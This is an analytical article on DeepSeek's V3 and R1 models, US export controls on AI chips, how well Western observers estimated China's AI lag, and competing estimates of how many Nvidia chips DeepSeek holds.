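# The DeepSeek surprise and the limits of judging Chinese AI capability by computing power

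## DeepSeek's two releases and the chip controls they tested

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence laboratory that belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two language models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American systems of the time. The United States had by then restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China for more than two years, and some observers had expected the restrictions to leave Chinese companies far behind. They were making a compute-based estimate, a judgement of a rival's AI capability based on the chips it probably has. DeepSeek's releases were an unusually public test of such estimates because anyone could download the models and check how capable they were.

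### The laboratory and its models

High-Flyer is a hedge fund that trades on Chinese markets by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who also runs DeepSeek, co-founded it in 2015, and by 2019 it ranked as the top hedge fund in China, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Such funds often run their own data centres, and their engineers work obsessively to make the hardware run faster. CSIS attributes part of the success of DeepSeek, which was founded in May 2023, to that habit and to the Nvidia chips that High-Flyer stockpiled before any American restriction applied.

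The first of the two releases was V3, a general-purpose language model that competes with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The programmer Willison spotted its files online before the company had announced anything (*deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*), and DeepSeek (2024) formally released it on 26 December. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that such models divide text into.

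V3 uses only 37 billion of those parameters to process a given token. It is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token to a few of the network's many sub-networks, so the amount of computation depends on the parameters in use, not the total. The idea was already familiar. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it to a 2020 Google translation system, and DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. The price was more surprising. DeepSeek put V3's training at under $6 million, excluding the cost of buying chips and hiring staff.

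R1 appeared on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers and can go back over any that look wrong. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this type, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, whereas DeepSeek published its method.

The training started from the base version of V3 and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a score tells it which attempts to favour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced 16 answers. A simple rule checked whether each was correct and in the required format. DeepSeek then compared every answer with the rest of its group:

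advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and that the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to write example solutions for the system to copy.

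R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only this way, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. When the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one, it reached 86.7%. But its output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start, a round of ordinary training on selected answers, and a second stage of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The newsletter item *DeepSeek releases R1, R1-Zero, and six smaller distilled models* reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition and 97.3% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems.

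DeepSeek (2025) advertised R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and charged $2.19 per million output tokens. According to VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount of output from o1, about 27 times as much.

### The reaction in January 2025

DeepSeek drew wide attention a week later. Over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, its app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, fell 17% and lost close to $600 billion in market value. That was the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, more than double the previous record of $279 billion, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, the chip designer Broadcom 17% and Oracle, which builds data centres, 14%. Meyer (2025) in *Fortune* put the loss across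 US stocks at over $1 trillion.

Investors reasoned that if a laboratory could build a model this good on modest hardware, the world might need fewer Nvidia processors than they had assumed when valuing the company's shares. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor disagreed and recommended buying, because they expected progress in AI to make the industry want more computing power. *DeepSeek*, the next morning's edition of a *Fortune* newsletter (Nusca, 2025), carried a similar argument that cheaper models would find many more uses, so total demand for chips could rise even as each use required less computing power. Nvidia's shares recovered most of the loss within weeks.

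In Washington the question was how far China had caught up. Trump told House Republicans on the Monday that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries". The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek 'wake-up call' for US tech giants* reports that he also said cheaper AI could be a positive development. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote that the race would be very competitive and that the country could not be complacent. The administration had announced a privately funded $500 billion AI infrastructure programme only days before, and Meyer thought the administration looked as blindsided as the investors.

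Thibaut (2025), in *What DeepSeek's breakthrough says (and doesn't say) about the 'AI race'*, observed that American policy debate had come to treat access to computing power as something like a "silver bullet". Wall Street had priced Nvidia on much the same belief.

### Compute, training and running a model

Both debates centered on compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Analysts measure it in two ways. The first is to count the arithmetic operations in a training run. A FLOP is one such operation on real numbers, such as a single multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second is to measure chip time in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of processor on which most AI runs, and a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. DeepSeek reported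 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3.

Training happens once for each version of a model, and for a large model it takes thousands of chips, constantly exchanging results, for weeks. Running the model, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute per answer, but that compute is needed again for every question a user asks. Reasoning models need more compute for inference because they generate hundreds or thousands of extra tokens before reaching an answer.

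V3 and R1 are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the parameters of their leading models private and sold access. Open weights make it harder to judge a country's AI by its chips, because users need enough hardware to run a model but not the hardware used to train it.

### American chip controls up to January 2025

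The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and the bureau would review most applications with a presumption of denial. The rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip can pass data to other chips. Interconnect speed matters in training because no single chip can hold a large model.

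Officials knew the controls would stop sales of Nvidia's A100, then the market leader, and of the H100 that was about to replace it. People in government told CSIS that officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. Officials also assumed Nvidia would need years to design a product that stayed under one of the two thresholds.

Nvidia could adapt the A100 to the export controls without years of work because it builds its chips with spare components and tiny electrical fuses, which let it disable a defective component and keep the rest working. By blowing the right fuses on a finished A100, the company could lower the chip's interconnect speed without reducing its processing power. The result was the A800, which it could legally sell in China. The H800, a version of the H100, was made in a similar way but took a little more re-engineering. Both chips were close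 enough to the originals that, according to one report cited by the think tank CSIS, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s.

Former officials told CSIS that the administration had understood the problem by December 2022. The bureau did not announce rules to correct it until 17 October 2023, and they came into force a month later, according to the law firm Covington (2023). Lowering a chip's interconnect speed no longer exempted it from the controls. Under the new test, as Export Compliance Daily summarised it at the time, a chip needs a licence if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more. This is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a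 score of 4,992, and the A800 has the same score. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance for their area, to prevent buyers from combining many smaller chips instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also extended the licence requirement, which already covered China and Macau, to several dozen other countries because it was concerned that chips sold there would end up in China. If a Chinese company tried to buy chips through one of those countries, the licence application would also face a presumption of denial.

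On 13 January 2025, a week before R1 and in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework went much further than earlier rules. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions, and a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, also describes tiered security conditions for receiving the best American technology. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Before enforcement began, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

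According to DeepSeek, V3 was trained on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2022 rule and which Chinese firms could buy legally for about a year. The 2023 rule had been in force for thirteen months when V3 appeared, but it did not remove the H800s already in Chinese data centres. The diffusion framework played no part. A dispute over whether the controls had failed began within days, but the two models mainly tested the 2022 rule, including the gap that had left the H800 legal to sell to China.

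### From chips to intelligence potential

The official case for the controls already used the same reasoning as a compute-based estimate. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that advanced chips enable AI systems, and that China was using such systems to speed up military decisions and improve signals intelligence, the interception of communications. It listed hindering "advanced intelligence collection and analysis" among the rule's aims. A year later the Bureau added the step between chips and AI systems by referring to advanced AI models trained on advanced chips.

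A regulator can rely on this argument as long as fewer chips mean less capability. But an analyst who wants to say how capable a rival is must estimate how much training compute its chips provide, how capable a model that compute can produce, and how much cyber and intelligence potential that model offers.

The count of chips comes first. It should cover the laboratory's whole fleet, owned and rented, and the analyst has to piece it together from sales figures, company statements and guesses about smuggling. Training compute then follows by multiplication:

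training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Ten thousand chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second would deliver about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they ran at 40% of that peak for 90 days, which is roughly nine times the figure for V3. This estimate depends on an assumption about what share of its chips the laboratory uses for one training run, because it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

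To estimate capability from training compute, the analyst looks at what earlier models achieved with a similar amount. This works only if the rival's methods are about as good as everyone else's. Effective compute is the quantity that should predict capability. It equals physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. Errors in these two factors also multiply, so someone who credits a laboratory with half its actual chips and half its actual efficiency will underestimate its effective compute by a factor of four. A laboratory can also train on a stronger model's outputs and gain more capability than its own compute would predict.

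The remaining step, to cyber and intelligence potential, relies most on untested assumptions. It assumes that a model that does well on mathematics and coding tests will also be good at finding weaknesses in software or sifting intercepted messages, and that a state's agencies can obtain and use the model. Chips matter again here because running a model at scale requires them. An agency that uses a model to read millions of messages a day needs hardware to run it, even if someone else paid for the training. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, Ball (2025) called this the better reason for export controls, because he thought economic and military advantage comes from running models very widely, not from having one that passes a given test.

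## What Western assessments expected before January 2025

Few of the people who estimated before 2025 how far China was behind in AI had worked through those steps. They usually gave a lag, meaning how long ago the leading models had reached the level of the follower's best current model, and mentioned chips as a reason for it. In 2023 and the first half of 2024, they typically put the lag at two years or a little more. V3 and R1 were roughly seven and four months, respectively, behind the American models they resembled. Reasoning from chips caused only part of the error, because some of the best-informed people had based their estimates on comparisons between models.

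### Where the two-year figure came from

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, found that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to produce models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He described this lag in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a 2023 interview in Asterisk.

In a June *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued that China was "years, not months" behind in language models. They wanted to persuade Washington that it could regulate AI without losing its lead. Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years. They also found the Chinese products they examined disappointing. WuDao 2.0, released in 2021, had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but only because it combined the predictions of several models. At the launch of its chatbot,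 Ernie Bot, Baidu showed only prerecorded examples.

Their estimate of the lag did not depend on chips, censorship, regulation or reliance on research published abroad, all of which they discussed later. They found 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones, which left the laboratories exposed to American restrictions. But they pointed out that Chinese groups could still legally rent the best American chips from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

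Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department administered the chip controls, told a defence forum in December 2023 that the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China" and would not let it catch up, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. She may have been referring to semiconductor design rather than AI models, since her preceding sentences, quoted in The Washington Times (2023), were about America's lead in designing chips. She cited the lead as a reason for the controls and did not claim that they had produced it.

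Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, tied the lag more directly to chips. In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a 2024 interview with Noema, Schmidt, who had recently visited China, put the country about two years behind and called its big technology companies "hobbled" by their lack of the best hardware. He did not think the export controls could stop them altogether, because a company can do the same training on slower chips if it buys more of them. He called the controls a "cost tax" that would make China take longer. In May 2024 he told a conference in Washington that the lead was probably two or three years, which he called "an eternity" in his world, according to Analytics India Magazine.

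Serving officials explained the theory behind the export controls more readily than they gave numbers. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, had argued as a professor that computing power mattered more than data in the competition with China. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls that he and several colleagues already believed this when they joined the Biden administration, and that they spent 2021 and 2022 putting the controls in place. He defended the policy in a public conversation at CSIS on 9 December 2024, recalling that the national security adviser had called in 2022 for "as large of a lead as possible" in computing and a few other fields (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). Buchanan did not say how large the lead had become. Neither he nor his interviewer mentioned DeepSeek, which released V3 seventeen days later.

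Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, gave the Financial Times an interview, *'We've impeded China'*, on his second-to-last day in office in January 2025. He compared the job to running down an alley throwing garbage cans, and conceded that American policy could only slow a country with smart engineers, money and government support.

### Three claims that were run together

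Schmidt claimed that compute limits capability, that the controls were already constraining China by 2024, and that China was therefore years behind. V3 and R1 count against some of these claims much more than others.

The claim that China was two years behind was the least accurate. If that had still been true in January 2025, China's best model would have been about as good as ChatGPT was in January 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. But GPT-4o, V3's rival, came out in May 2024, and o1 came out that September. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, estimated the American lead at three to six months.

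V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4, so the 21 months between their releases overstate the lag, although Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, researchers at the think tank RAND, described V3 in The Wire China as "GPT-4-level". Counting models that American companies had not yet released also makes the lag longer. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security noted in War on the Rocks that R1 trailed OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced in December. Heim and Sihao Huang wrote that the leading American companies keep their best capabilities private. The true lag was therefore probably longer than four months, but neither comparison shows that it was close to two years.

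This result should not count against Toner, Xiao and Ding as it does against Schmidt. They were describing mid-2023, when Ding's measurement for GPT-3 was the best evidence available, and they allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". Their figure became outdated as the models improved, but others kept repeating it. To avoid that mistake, people needed to test newer Chinese models, and a better count of Chinese chips would not have helped.

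The government's own evidence made it doubtful that the controls were already binding. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the chips Nvidia was selling to China under the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (CSIS report, reproduced in The Republic of Agora, 2025). Anyone who read the bureau's rules carefully could therefore have known that the controls had barely reduced the quality of Chinese training hardware in their first year, and that laboratories would keep using the chips they had bought.

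The controls had some effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview translated by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". So Schmidt was right to call the controls a tax on Chinese developers, but "hobbled" was too strong a word for their effect by 2024.

The broader claim that compute limits capability still largely held after DeepSeek's models appeared. The models showed that a laboratory could reach a given level with less compute than many people had supposed, but not that extra compute had stopped being useful, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with five times as many chips. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary argues that a small amount of compute had produced impressive results in reasoning models, and that a large amount would almost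 certainly produce much better ones. That expectation is reasonable, but V3 and R1 could neither confirm nor refute it.

Even if the controls had been binding, that would not have meant China was years behind. To estimate the lag of a rival with a quarter as many chips, an analyst needs a way to convert that shortage into months, and none of these statements provided one.

### Who saw it coming

Schmidt publicly changed his mind two months before R1's release. At Harvard on 18 November 2024, he said that the United States was falling behind China, having said a year earlier that it was ahead. According to The Harvard Crimson (2024), he explained that he and other experts had never expected to contain software, because it leaks, but had thought they could constrain hardware, and "it worked for a while". In a Bloomberg interview about his new book, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt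 on AI competition*, he said he had believed that China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong". He had changed his mind because of Chinese models released in the previous few weeks, including Alibaba's Qwen.

Schmidt inferred the quality of China's chips from the quality of its models. At Harvard he suggested that Chinese companies had matched American hardware by building their own powerful chips in sufficient numbers. This was a poor explanation, because Lin and Heim describe Huawei's AI chips as uncompetitive and DeepSeek said that it had trained V3 on Nvidia's. He also overestimated China's position, since a country whose best models are several months behind is not winning. But he noticed before most people that the two-year figure was out of date.

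Other observers were watching DeepSeek itself. The company released V2, the predecessor of V3, in May 2024, and according to Ball, AI researchers had thought well of its papers and models for at least a year before R1. On 27 November 2024 ChinaTalk published a profile titled "Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race". By then DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1, and Heim and Huang point out that its benchmark results had been public since that month. These results were the most useful warning, because they showed that a Chinese laboratory had a reasoning model within about two months of o1's first appearance, even if the finished version was still to come.

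Many more people said afterwards that they had not been surprised. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford, said on a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast that the university's AI faculty had been following DeepSeek for a couple of years. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, had heard the same from people at American AI companies. The journalist Karen Hao said in Tech Policy Press' *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink* that training a good model with far fewer resources was technically no surprise. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months* reports that Lee Kai-fu, who heads the Chinese start-up 01.AI, told Reuters he had previously thought the gap between Chinese and American AI was six to nine months.

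These recollections are weaker evidence than the profile or the preview, because people tend to overestimate afterward how much they knew beforehand. The Stanford researchers knew that DeepSeek was good, but Zegart does not report that any of them had predicted it would be the first to match o1.

OpenAI came closest to a correct forecast. Before releasing its first reasoning model, the company told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, but OpenAI had expected an American laboratory to do so first. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, described the episode at a conference in June 2025 and called the outcome "jarring" for the company and the government (The Washington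 Times, 2025).

A further group argued that the controls would take time to work. Heim and Huang wrote that real restrictions had begun only in October 2023 and that Chinese companies were still running data centres equipped before then. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* also suggests that the controls might not have had time to take full effect. These arguments all appeared after R1, and a sceptic could fairly suspect an excuse, because the controls could never be judged a failure if their effects were always said to be still to come.

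The argument is stronger because the bureau had admitted the flaw in its first rule well before anyone had to explain DeepSeek, and because Heim and Huang made a prediction that could be proved wrong, which is more useful than a general appeal for patience. Chinese data centres held tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building for hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang therefore expected the difficulty to appear when the Chinese centres needed replacing or expanding, especially if the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train.

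### Whether it was an intelligence failure

Little has been published about what American intelligence agencies believed. In its annual threat assessment of February 2024, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) listed AI among Beijing's technology priorities. It judged that China would struggle to make high-quality, cutting-edge chips in large numbers without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. The section on China's technology gives no estimate of how far behind Chinese AI models were. In the foreword, the agencies offer policymakers more information in a classified setting, so they may have had an estimate that they did not publish.

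The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, so at least a few people in the national security agencies knew of it. Yet senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, and the article infers from this that the agencies had not warned of what DeepSeek had achieved.

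Others have drawn that conclusion with little evidence. Chip Usher of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, told The Cipher Brief that he would "hazard a guess" that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough. He said he had no access to current intelligence and was judging by how markets and policymakers had reacted. Zegart says that the CIA was surprised but does not explain how she knows.

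The public evidence shows that policymakers were unprepared, but it is not enough to establish an intelligence failure. The agencies may have made a wrong estimate or none at all, which would call for better collection and analysis. Or an analyst may have written an accurate estimate that never reached a senior official, or that the official did not believe. In that case, the government would need better ways of getting a warning heard. Policymakers would have looked equally surprised either way, and nobody outside government can tell which happened without a dated assessment from before January 2025.

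Intelligence agencies could have misjudged DeepSeek for two reasons. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that many people in American national security still saw China as a "smash-and-grab" operation that stole data and intellectual property. An analyst with that view could have counted DeepSeek's chips correctly and still underrated what its engineers would do with them. Fortune also reported in January 2023 that officials had worried for years about how little the agencies invested in publicly available sources. Because DeepSeek published its methods and gave away its models, that lack of investment would have hindered an accurate estimate more than any shortage of spies.

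Ding told the Senate intelligence committee in September 2023 that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to deploy AI, and he pointed to its low adoption of cloud computing and industrial software, according to Delaney in the *South China Morning Post*. R1 is consistent with his claim, since a country can build an excellent model and still be slow to use it. But a senator who concluded that China was behind in general would have been less prepared for R1.

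Of the publicly known estimates, OpenAI's briefing comes closest to being a correct one that officials failed to act on, but it was an incomplete warning. Officials heard that competitors were months behind, and they could have fully accepted this while still assuming that those competitors were in California rather than China.

Investors had much less excuse. Correct information about V3 and its training cost had been public for a month before Nvidia's shares fell sharply, but they did not use it. Institutional Investor calls DeepSeek an "open secret" and suggests that investors did not take it seriously because they believed the American lead was insurmountable.

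Hindsight makes some of the failure look worse than it was. The Cipher Brief's article lists signs that analysts might have noticed from 2023, including admiring profiles in the Chinese press, a large new office and generous computing subsidies in DeepSeek's home city of Hangzhou. Many Chinese companies that never built anything remarkable would have shown the same signs. An analyst who raised the alarm about every one of them would have been wrong nearly every time, as the people excited by WuDao 2.0 had been. Toner, Xiao and Ding recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials made policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

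It is also unclear how many people still believed China was years behind by the end of 2024. Schmidt had withdrawn his estimate in November. Ball wrote after R1 that "many observers" had assumed o1's method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's, and Chilukuri wrote that R1 had humbled those who put China years behind, but neither named anyone in those passages. Some of the confident forecasters DeepSeek supposedly embarrassed may have been repeating a 2023 figure without much thought.

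Spotting DeepSeek among hundreds of Chinese start-ups in 2023 would have taken luck or unusual judgement, but analysts did not need hindsight to recognise its capability in the last two months before January 2025. From November 2024 anyone could read the results of the R1 preview, and from late December anyone could download V3 and test it. By the new year, an estimate that still put China two years behind was wrong because nobody had checked it against the model. The intelligence community's public view eventually changed, and its March 2026 threat assessment called China the "most capable competitor" in AI, according to The Cipher Brief. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the argument in Washington was over how quickly China was catching up.

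## Counting the chips a laboratory can use

To estimate what DeepSeek might build after V3 and R1, an analyst has to start from all the chips the company owns or rents. In early 2025, published counts of DeepSeek's chips ranged from 2,048 to about 50,000. People were mostly counting different things, so their actual disagreement was smaller than that range.

### Where the numbers come from

Technical papers are the most exact source. Researchers report the type and number of chips used in a training run so that other engineers can judge the method, but they have no reason to list chips used for other work. They may also have a legal reason not to disclose which chips they used. CSIS points out that Nvidia has never been able to sell the H100 legally in China, so DeepSeek would be admitting to a breach of American law if it reported using H100s.

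Nvidia's accounts give sales totals for whole countries. In the year to 31 October 2023, which covers most of the period when Chinese firms could buy the H800, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China, according to CSIS. Some of those sales were of chips that few people use for AI, and Nvidia sorts its revenue by billing location, which can be far from the data centre. The total is also too large to show how many chips any one laboratory bought. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, 10,000 H800s would have cost $300 million, about 3% of those sales, and the total could have included five times as many.

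Reports of orders are more specific, but they come before delivery. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described orders worth over $16 billion from three Chinese firms for more than 1.3 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. The IFP warned that delivery would more than double China's stock of H20s. An analyst who counted the ordered chips as part of a fleet would have greatly overestimated its size if they never arrived.

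Customs declarations cover goods that crossed a border, but they are little help in counting smuggled chips, because smugglers declare something else or ship through a third country. Court and enforcement records fill part of that gap, but they cover only people whom investigators already suspect, and they often appear years after the shipment.

Rental contracts can be just as hard to connect to a laboratory. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traced the deal through paperwork for Nscale's planned American share sale. The paperwork did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document named only a "significant customer" called Spring (SG) Pte Ltd. Spring, which supplied 73% of Nscale's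 revenue in 2025, was a ByteDance subsidiary, and readers had to know that to tell who was renting the chips.

Leaks and network scans sometimes reveal undeclared hardware. *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* (Liu) reports that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom. American rules bar these chips from China. The finding is good evidence that some banned chips are in use, but 32 chips are far too few to support an estimate of the total.

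Analysts can also estimate chip numbers from data centres and the electricity they draw. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis and put their capacity at over 24 gigawatts. Earlier published estimates differed by a factor of 15, partly because the largest tenant files no American-style annual report and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Even a perfect map would not show which chips each building holds or who uses them.

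### DeepSeek's chips, from 2,048 to 50,000

DeepSeek says it used 2,048 H800s for the V3 training run, which drew attention for costing under $6 million. It never offered that figure as a count of all its chips. Training R1 a few weeks later took fewer chips. In *DeepSeek-R1* the company reports using 64 servers of eight H800s each, or 512 chips, which ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. The number fell because the job was smaller, so neither figure shows how many chips DeepSeek had.

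By mid-2022 DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 A100s and spent over 1.2 billion yuan, about $180 million, on two data centres, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many. Liang Wenfeng has said High-Flyer's holdings grew from one chip at the start to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. High-Flyer bought the A100s to trade shares, and it is unclear how many it later handed over to DeepSeek.

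DeepSeek confirmed in September 2025 that it had at least some A100s. In supplementary material to the version of the R1 paper published in Nature, it wrote that it had used them to prepare its experiments on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. According to a Reuters story carried by CTV News, the company had never before acknowledged owning any. DeepSeek did not say how many it had. A reader of its earlier papers would have missed a large part of the fleet, since descriptions of a final run rarely include preparatory work.

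The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which cited anonymous industry sources. Early in 2025 it estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The technology site heise online, in *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive*, also counts the estimate's 10,000 A100s, for a total of 60,000, and describes the H100s as grey-market imports.

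The 50,000 chips are about 24 times the 2,048 in the V3 paper, and the breakdown shows where the difference comes from:

50,000 ÷ 2,048 = (10,000 ÷ 2,048) × (20,000 ÷ 10,000) × (50,000 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 4.9 × 2 × 2.5

SemiAnalysis thinks the companies own 4.9 times as many H800s as one training run used. Adding the H100s doubles the count, and this is the only step that implies a breach of the export controls. Adding the H20s, which were legal when Nvidia introduced them, multiplies the count by another 2.5.

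Counting every chip as one also overstates what the H20s add to training. Nvidia rates the H20 at about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, against about 989 trillion for the H800 and H100, so it would take almost seven H20s to match the processing power of one H800. The H20 is much more useful for running a finished model, because it has plenty of fast memory. Together, the 50,000 Hopper chips have the processing power of about 24,500 H800s, or 12 times that of the V3 cluster. Without the disputed H100s, they would have that of about 14,500, or 7 times. The argument over smuggling therefore affects this estimate of DeepSeek's training hardware by a factor of about 1.7, which matters, but much less than whether the estimate covers only the V3 cluster or the whole fleet.

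The same conversion gives a more useful range than 2,048 to 50,000. An A100 has about 32% of an H800's processing power. Counting only the chips in DeepSeek's paper and the report on High-Flyer gives 2,048 H800s and 10,000 A100s, equal to about 5,200 H800s. The full SemiAnalysis estimate, including A100s, is equal to about 27,600 H800s, about five times as many.

The lower number is almost certainly too low, because a company would rarely commit every H800 it owned to a single training run. The higher number, 50,000, depends on sources that nobody outside SemiAnalysis can check. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, roughly nine times what High-Flyer had reportedly spent on its two data centres by 2022. That is a lot for a hedge fund to spend, but not impossible. Many later articles repeat the higher number, but they are not independent evidence for it if they all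 took it from SemiAnalysis.

Some people repeated the figure incorrectly. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise suggests that he may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. That mistake would double the estimate of DeepSeek's Hopper processing power and make a mostly legal fleet look entirely illegal.

### Whether DeepSeek used banned chips

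In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. When the Nature paper appeared in September, Nvidia also confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before the restrictions on them took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. In its papers, DeepSeek says it used H800s for the training runs and A100s for preparation.

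The A100s do not support the officials' allegation, because High-Flyer bought its more than 10,000 before October 2022, when Nvidia could still sell them to anyone in China. Nvidia's statement does not refute the allegation either. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, but it knows much less about what its customers' customers did with the chips, and it had a commercial interest in the answer. The officials may have had intelligence that they could not publish. Their agreement with SemiAnalysis about the H100s would be stronger evidence if it were clear that they and SemiAnalysis had not relied on the same people.

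DeepSeek's published methods are also evidence of which chips it had. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, observed that many of them make sense mainly for chips with slow connections to one another, which was the H800's weakness. Engineers with many H100s would have had little reason to develop them. CSIS takes this as a strong sign that DeepSeek owned many H800s and that a model as good as V3 can be trained on H800s alone. But DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s and kept H100s for other work, and CSIS mentions Chinese press reports that it used H100s for R1.

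In *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), a University of Virginia group reports no technical evidence that DeepSeek evaded export controls. The group calculated that DeepSeek's methods would produce the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but it could not confirm that DeepSeek had used those chips. It concluded that nobody can currently determine with certainty from a claimed result what hardware produced it.

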